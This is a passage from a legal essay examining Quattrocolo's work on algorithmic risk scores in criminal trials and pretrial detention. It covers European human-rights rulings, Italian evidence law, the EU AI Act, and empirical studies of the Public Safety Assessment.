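The European Court of Human Rights asks how much the disputed evidence mattered and whether the defence had other protection. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), it held that a conviction resting solely or decisively on an absent witness's statement can be fair, but only if strong safeguards make up for the disadvantage to the defence. It took a similar approach to digital evidence in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he was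 said to have used an encrypted messaging app. He never received the raw data. The court found his trial unfair because the Turkish courts had not given him a genuine opportunity to challenge the evidence, but it did not say that such evidence must always be excluded.

These rulings support Quattrocolo's account of the problem better than her solution. A sentence that depended heavily on an unverifiable score could be challenged under Article 6, especially if the judge refused independent testing and ignored the defence's objections. Using a score that merely confirmed other evidence would probably not breach that article. A general exclusionary rule would therefore have to come from national law, which may protect defendants more strongly than the European Convention requires. Italy already has the means to enforce such a rule, since Article 191 of its Code of Criminal Procedure forbids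 the use of evidence obtained in breach of a legal prohibition.

### What the defendant needs to know

Lasagni and Contissa (2020), in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, start from a different guarantee, the right to an effective remedy. A defendant cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on, whether or not the prosecutor knows more. Relying on this right avoids the difficulty of applying equality of arms when everyone is equally ignorant.

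Lasagni and Contissa are also stricter than Quattrocolo about drawing conclusions about an individual from group data, which she accepts if the model is good enough. They read Article 6 as assuming that the court will assess the defendant's own position. Judges may consider comparable people, but a result drawn from group data cannot replace reasons specific to the defendant. They doubt that fairness elsewhere in the trial could make up for a breach of this rule. A sentence based on a score alone would breach it, but the rule does not clearly forbid a judge to consult a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line.

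Both accounts require more than disclosure of the source code. In a system that learns from data, the code shows how the program learns but not the resulting model. Lasagni and Contissa cite France's former system for allocating university places. A public body supported access to the code in 2016, but experts examining it could not fully reconstruct how the system reached its results because they lacked information about the databases that supplied its inputs. A defendant would similarly need the data about him that the system used, a list of the factors that affected his score and their weights, and an intelligible explanation of the result.

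Partial disclosure can still be useful. HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, developed with the University of Cambridge, used 33 pieces of information, including age, criminal record and postcode. Because some of its workings were public, researchers could establish that its designers had preferred to overestimate risk, so it was more likely to label a low-risk person high risk than the reverse. A judge would want to know that before reading a score, because it affects how to interpret a high rating.

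### Trade secrets before the Council of State

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has been much less accommodating to software companies than the Wisconsin Supreme Court was. The leading cases arose from software that the education ministry used to assign teachers to posts. In judgment 2270/2019, the Council held that people must be able to understand an algorithm that a public authority uses to make decisions about them. In judgment 8472/2019, it added that a company's interest in confidentiality cannot limit this principle, because a company that supplies software to a public authority accepts the authority's duty of transparency. The Council confirmed this position in judgment 881/2020.

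A regional administrative court in Lazio had already decided in 2017 that a general description of the software was not enough and that the ministry had to hand over the source code. Company secrets still have some protection, however. Quattrocolo notes that in judgment 30/2020 the Council recognised the software's owner as a party whose interests disclosure might harm, so the owner can oppose disclosure in court.

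She treats these rulings as a guide for Italian law, although they concern public administration and do not bind criminal courts. The comparison supports giving defendants access, since it would be strange to let a teacher sent to the wrong province inspect the software but not someone facing prison. It also suggests a refinement to her exclusion proposal. If a trade secret prevents inspection, a court can order disclosure, if necessary to an independent expert bound by confidentiality, and exclude the score only if the owner refuses. If the software's design makes it impossible to reconstruct how the score was produced, disclosure will not help, and exclusion is easier to justify.

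### Italy's bar on character experts

These questions seldom arise for an adult on trial in Italy because of Article 220(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure. It forbids expert reports on whether the defendant is a habitual or professional criminal, on any tendency to offend, and on character, personality or mental qualities that do not result from illness. A psychiatrist may therefore report on a defendant's mental disorder, but a criminologist may not report that a healthy defendant is likely to reoffend. Quattrocolo concludes that an assessment based on a psychological or criminological theory of risk is inadmissible for deciding either guilt or the sentence.

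The rule makes particular sense where one court decides guilt and sentence together, because the judges would see a report describing the defendant as dangerous before deciding whether he committed the offence. In an American sentencing hearing, guilt has already been decided.

The bar nevertheless leaves Italian judges to assess an offender's capacity to commit crime without expert help. Article 133 of the Criminal Code requires them to consider this capacity when setting a sentence, and to infer it from such things as motives, character, criminal record and living conditions. Quattrocolo calls the exclusion "apparently" antiquated, but does not propose simply abolishing it. Freely admitting risk scores instead would replace the judge's untested intuition with a number that might be no better.

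Italian law prohibits expert reports on a defendant's tendency to offend, and having software produce the forecast should not change that. Article 189 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows a judge to admit evidence that the law does not regulate, if it can establish the facts and does not violate a person's moral freedom. A computer printout should not qualify as a new kind of evidence under this article, because the prohibition already covers such forecasts.

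Article 220(2) makes an exception for the enforcement of sentences and security measures. Quattrocolo (2022), in *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale*, observes that psychological and criminological assessment becomes useful at this stage for planning a prisoner's treatment. Juvenile proceedings are another exception, because judges may hear experts on a young defendant's personality. A tool like SAVRY could therefore be used more easily in an Italian juvenile court than COMPAS could in an adult trial, though its reliability could still be challenged.

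### What European Union law adds

In December 2018, a Council of Europe commission adopted an ethical charter, the first European instrument specifically on AI in courts. It calls for respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, secure and good-quality data, transparency, and user control. The charter is not binding, so a defendant cannot have a score excluded merely because it does not comply.

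A binding EU rule, Article 11 of Directive 2016/680 on personal data in criminal matters, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including human intervention. Quattrocolo's automated penalty orders would need such a law. A sentencing judge who considers a score along with other evidence seems to fall outside the prohibition. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held under a parallel rule that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a judge who nearly always follows a risk score.

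The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with crime prediction more directly. It bans AI systems that predict whether someone will offend based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026) explains. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it probably does not cover most scores at sentencing. The Act's preamble describes the concern as judging people on such predictions without a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and without human assessment. Someone a court has just convicted is in a different position, particularly if the tool also uses their criminal record.

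Under the Act, such a score would instead normally count as high-risk. That category includes systems that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts or apply the law to them. Their makers and users must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Defendants must be told that a court has used the system and be given an explanation of its role in the decision. This falls short of what Quattrocolo asks for, because a court can explain a score's role without being able to reconstruct how the software produced it.

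An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to uses such as sentencing and assessing the risk of reoffending from December 2, 2027. Even then, classifying a tool as high-risk will not make it admissible, because the Act leaves other legal restrictions in place, including Article 220(2). The Act covers only machine-based systems, so it will not apply to a paper tool such as SAVRY, even if the science behind it is poor.

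### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. Article 15 of Law 132/2025 reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that courts may use only software that the justice ministry has authorised, for organisational or procedural support. The court tools in its survey assign cases, schedule hearings and analyse earlier judgments, among other tasks, but none gives a judge a score for a defendant's risk.

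The wording of Article 15 leaves open whether a judge may consult a risk score, because a judge who reads one and then makes up her own mind has still made the decision. Gianluca Grasso, a judge of Italy's highest ordinary court, reads the law more strictly, as ruling out any use of AI in evaluating evidence or in judicial reasoning. The government was due to adopt decrees regulating lawful and unlawful uses of AI, but in June 2026 these were still drafts.

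Some Italian scholars are looking for ways to regulate the tools instead of excluding them. Pulito's *Algoritmi predittivi e valutazione della pericolosità sociale* (2025) examines the prospects for their "fair use" under the AI Act and Law 132/2025. Alessia Di Domenico's chapter in *Intelligenza artificiale* (Basile, Biasi and colleagues, 2025) ends with guiding principles for using risk tools properly. Quattrocolo is closer to these writers than her exclusion proposal might suggest, because she would admit a scientifically valid and verifiable tool wherever national law allowed that kind of evidence.

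In Italy, the obvious place for regulated use is the enforcement stage, where the bar in Article 220(2) does not apply. But if Grasso's reading is right, Law 132/2025 would prevent judges from relying on AI-generated scores there too. A psychologist could still assess the same prisoner with a paper form, even if the AI software were more accurate and its makers had disclosed exactly how it worked.

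## Can a risk score inform detention before trial?

In *Forecasting the future while investigating the past*, Quattrocolo concedes that a validated risk score might help a judge decide whether to detain a suspect, provided the judge still gives full reasons. She had previously held that Italian law excludes such tools both before and at trial. The concession is small, because she would rather give judges better information about the suspect than a score. She reaches this position by comparing scores with an older device, the legal presumption that people facing certain charges are dangerous.

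### Predicting from a thin file

Detention before conviction is the exception. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a court needs relevant and sufficient reasons to hold a suspect, and in *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016) the European Court of Human Rights applied that requirement from the first detention order. The traditional grounds are the risks of flight and of tampering with evidence, and many legislatures have added the risk of a serious new crime. Germany did so in 1964 for suspects in serious sex cases, and the United States did so in 1984 for federal cases. The US Supreme Court upheld the American law in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), reasoning that such detention is a way to regulate danger, not a punishment.

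Quattrocolo thinks this newer ground for detention is the main threat to the presumption of innocence. A court can detain someone to protect the trial, for example if they might destroy documents. But if it detains them because they might commit a robbery, the detention serves the same purpose as imprisoning a convicted robber, even though no court has yet found them guilty of the charge.

The case file usually contains little information before trial. Italian law requires the judge to infer the risk of further crime from the circumstances of the alleged offence and from the suspect's personality, as shown by past conduct and criminal record. The judge must still explain why this particular person is likely to offend.

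### Presuming the danger

Italy's 1988 Code of Criminal Procedure required judges to decide on detention before trial case by case. The prosecutor had to show serious indications of guilt and a specific risk, and the judge could order prison custody only if no milder measure would do. In 1991 emergency legislation changed Article 275(3) for a list of organised-crime offences. Once there were serious indications of guilt, the judge had to presume a risk unless the evidence showed that none existed, and also had to presume that only prison could contain it. The suspect could not rebut the second presumption. Quattrocolo explains that the amendment was meant to spare judges a discretionary decision that might expose them to retaliation.

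For an ordinary charge, the prosecutor must explain why the suspect might flee and why house arrest would not prevent it. A suspect on the 1991 list had to prove that he posed no risk at all, and evidence that house arrest would work was irrelevant. The judge could justify detention in two sentences, one noting that the charge was on the list and the other that nothing in the file rebutted the presumption.

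Parliament shortened the list of offences in 1995 but in 2009 extended it well beyond organised crime. In judgment 265/2010, which concerned sexual offences, the Constitutional Court struck down the irrebuttable part of the presumption for those crimes. It held that such a presumption is arbitrary if it is easy to think of real cases that contradict the generalisation behind it. Prison may be the only way to cut a mafia member's ties to a lasting organisation with local roots, but a man accused of sexual assault may have acted alone, and house arrest might be enough. The Court also relied on the presumption of innocence in Article 27 of the Constitution, because automatic custody was functioning as a penalty. Quattrocolo mistakenly says it relied on a different principle in that article, that punishment should rehabilitate.

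The irrebuttable presumption still applies to subversive association, terrorism and mafia membership, while suspects can rebut both presumptions for the other listed crimes. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the mafia rule in *Pantano v. Italy* (2003), although it had said in *Ilijkov v. Bulgaria* (2001) that making detainees prove they should be released reverses the rule in Article 5.

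Under the US Bail Reform Act of 1984, judges also presume that no release conditions will be adequate for certain defendants, including those facing serious drug or firearm charges and some with a conviction for a crime committed on bail. Quattrocolo compares this with the Italian rule, but the US rule is milder. Since *United States v. Jessup* (1985), federal appeal courts have generally required the defendant only to produce some evidence against the presumption. The government must then still persuade the judge, who must give written reasons for detention.

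Even so, the share of federal defendants held before trial rose from 53% in 2000 to 59% in 2016, according to figures by Amaryllis Austin that Quattrocolo cites, and the average stay reached 255 days. A 1984 rule cannot by itself explain a rise after 2000, but the figures gave reformers a reason to look for something more precise.

Quattrocolo points out that presumptions and statistical models both infer an unknown fact from a known one. Researchers can test a model's forecasts against what happened, whereas a legislature can enact a presumption without testing it.

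### Two American tools

The federal courts introduced the Pretrial Risk Assessment tool, or PTRA, in 2010. Christopher Lowenkamp designed it using about 200,000 federal cases from 2001 to 2007 in which the defendant had been released. Officers score eleven items covering the current charge, pending charges, earlier convictions, missed hearings, age, education, work, housing, drug problems and citizenship. The total, from 0 to 15, puts the defendant in one of five categories for the likelihood of missing court, being rearrested or having release revoked. Austin found that the tool identified high-risk defendants better than the presumptions, which depend mainly on the charge.

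State and local courts more often use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. The PSA has nine factors: age, whether the current charge is violent, pending charges, and six items about earlier convictions, imprisonment and missed hearings. It does not consider race, work or housing. It produces a score from one to six for failure to appear, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

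APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the PSA's three results into one score. This matters legally because, if Quattrocolo is right that detention to prevent crime is harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence than detention to prevent flight, a judge needs to know which risk is high. A PTRA category does not separate the two risks. Neither tool estimates the risk of tampering with evidence, so neither could help a European judge assess that ground for detention.

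### Scoring one defendant

Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old man for burglary while he is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction. He missed a hearing eight months ago and another four years ago, and the court issued a warrant each time. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points for failure to appear:

- The pending shoplifting charge adds one point.
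- The earlier conviction adds one.
- One missed hearing in the past two years adds two (two or more would add four).
- A missed hearing more than two years ago adds one.

He has five points out of seven, which convert to a score of five out of six. Courts must use software for this arithmetic to avoid human error. Each report has to show the results for all nine factors, so anyone can check the arithmetic, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

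The next table compares the official conversion with results from Multnomah County, Oregon. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) counted how many of 7,077 people there missed a hearing and had a warrant issued against them.

| Total points | Score | Missed a hearing in Multnomah County |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 27.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 35.3% |
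| 5 or 6 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 7 | 6 | 43.2% |

In Multnomah County, more than half the people with this man's score came to all their hearings, as did more than half of those with the highest score. The score describes that group rather than him, and the rules exclude facts that might help. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts assessors to official records and bars anything the person says in an interview, so a steady job or a sick child at home cannot change the result.

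The shoplifting charge also counts against him, although no one has proved it. If a court had acquitted him the day before his arrest, he would have had four points and a score of four. A pending charge counts for even more on the scale for new arrests, where it adds three of a possible thirteen points. A tool meant to protect people who are presumed innocent therefore uses an unproven accusation as a sign of risk. A pending charge may be a good predictor, but a judge who relies on it should be able to explain why doing so is fair.

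### What the failure-to-appear score measures

Quattrocolo wrote in 2021 that no sufficiently convincing academic research showed the failure-to-appear factors to be relevant, and that the field lacked comprehensive and fully independent studies. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) had already examined 164,597 Kentucky cases in *Public safety assessment*. They found the PSA's accuracy in line with accepted norms, although the failure-to-appear scores worked differently by race. But the foundation behind the PSA had paid for the study, so it did not meet her standard of independence.

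In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) of the University of New Mexico analysed 10,872 felony cases for the state's courts. Court attendance fell with each step up the scale, from 90% of people with a score of one to 48.5% of those with a six. But the data were poor. The researchers had to leave out about 80% of the cases they received and had no record of race or ethnicity for almost two-thirds of those they kept. They say they studied only people who had been released, but their description of the sample counts only 83% as released.

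In Multnomah County the score separated people less sharply. Someone who missed a hearing had a higher score than someone who did not about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In felony cases, where detention is more often at stake, the figure was 59%, which Lovins and Magnuson call weak evidence. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found weak evidence that missed hearings did not always rise by a similar amount with each step up in score.

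These studies answer part of Quattrocolo's objection by showing that the four factors modestly predict missed hearings, but they do not show that the factors predict flight. Someone who forgets a hearing or cannot get time off work counts as having failed to appear once the court issues a warrant, even though they have not fled. An Italian judge must find a real and present danger that the suspect will flee, and Italian courts can often try a defendant who knows about the trial and chooses not to attend. Quattrocolo notes that countries disagree about whether attendance is a duty, but she does not apply this to the American scale. That disagreement may be a better reason for European courts to distrust the score than the shortage of independent research.

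### What judges do with the scores

Even an accurate tool might not forecast better than judges do, and Quattrocolo explains why the two are hard to compare. A judge's decision is a poor record of the judge's forecast. A judge may detain someone because flight seems likely, or may set bail intending to release the person but overestimate what he can pay. A judge may also consider whether detention is proportionate to the charge. In addition, nobody learns whether the people who stayed in jail would have come to court.

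She relies heavily on the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson, whose 2018 study followed Kentucky after a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and rose more for people rated low or moderate risk. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

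Quattrocolo gives a bleaker account, in which detention became more common than it was before the law. Both accounts can be right, because one is based on the kind of bail judges set and the other on who got out. She adds that Kentucky's switch to the PSA in 2013 had no significant effect on release rates. The early gain and much of its decline therefore reflect judges' habits more than the quality of any particular tool.

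A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives stronger evidence about the PSA itself. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, staff calculated a score in every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), showing the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, though they became more lenient towards women. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by the researchers who ran the trial, uses it to compare judges with the tool. The tool's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions.

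A trial in four Utah counties comes closer to Italian conditions, because judges there make the first decision from written files, without a live hearing. It also removes part of the difficulty Quattrocolo describes, because the judges worked in an online system and the researchers could therefore see everything each judge saw (*Triage Score*, 2026).

Defenders of the tools reply that a score cannot help if judges ignore it. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argues that scores can reduce detention when courts use them. That is plausible, but the judges in Kentucky and Dane County had the scores and mostly decided cases as they had before.

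### Quattrocolo's change of view

Quattrocolo had ruled out pre-trial tools because Article 220(2) of the Italian code bars expert reports about character and the tendency to offend. In the 2021 article she still believes that it rules them out, but she has begun to think that better decisions depend less on better legal formulas than on better-informed judges. On this view, standards from outside the law might guide a judge towards a more individualised decision, and possibly reduce detention, if they were accurate and validated and did not replace full reasons. She says she is not proposing actuarial tools as the solution for Italy.

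The legal obstacle may be weaker than Quattrocolo assumes. Article 273(1-bis) of the Code lists the rules of evidence that apply when a judge assesses indications of guilt before trial, and Article 220 is not among them. Because the list concerns guilt rather than risk, the omission does not settle whether Article 220 bars risk scores before trial, but supporters of pre-trial tools can cite it in an argument they would not have at trial.

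Marcello Daniele, another Italian scholar of criminal procedure, foresaw in 2019 that scores could displace or weaken the judge's reasoning, and Quattrocolo cites him when she insists on full reasons. The Dane County result is only partly reassuring. If judges decide much as they did before, the score is not making the decision for them. But they may still quote it to support a conclusion they had already reached, since citing a score is easier than explaining why a suspect would flee.

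In 2015 Italy required judges to give much more detailed reasons for detention, but Quattrocolo reports that the long lists of points to cover improved neither the quality of review nor the detention rate. A duty that judges can satisfy with standard phrases will not limit a score's influence on their decisions. To limit it, the judge would have to explain which facts about this suspect make the score believable or misleading.

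Multnomah County avoids part of the problem because judges there use scores only to decide how closely to monitor people they release, not whether to detain someone. A similar rule in Italy could let judges use a low score to support a milder measure but forbid them to use a high one to justify prison.

### Better information, or another kind of score?

Quattrocolo would prefer to use digital analysis to build a fuller picture of the suspect. For example, a judge who learned that a woman was caring for a close relative might see that she was very unlikely to flee. With more facts, judges would have less need for presumptions or scores. Quattrocolo sees no special danger to the presumption of innocence as long as the purpose is to protect the proceedings. She would require the information to be reliable and neutral, and designers to build the software for criminal cases with fundamental rights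 in mind.

Those conditions are harder to meet than her brief treatment suggests. The PSA needs only a few official records, while a "complete profile" might draw on messages, movements, spending and contacts, including those of relatives under no suspicion. In *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the police generally need approval from a court or independent authority before they search a phone's data. The prosecution would normally compile the profile, and an old address or another person's account could make a settled suspect look ready to leave. A defence lawyer could take weeks to check thousands of records for such an error, compared with minutes for a score based on four published factors.

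What the software reports also matters. It may report a fact that both sides can verify, such as that a suspect lives with two young children. But if it uses her data to predict that she is "unlikely to flee", it is a risk-assessment tool, whatever its makers call it, and needs the same validation as other such tools.

Suspects could often supply the useful facts themselves. Quattrocolo wanted digital information partly because Italian judges ordered detention without meeting the suspect. Since August 2024, Law 114/2024 has required judges to question the suspect first in some cases, but not where the prosecutor argues that the suspect may flee or tamper with evidence. So a woman whom the judge suspects of planning to flee still cannot tell the judge about her children until after her arrest.
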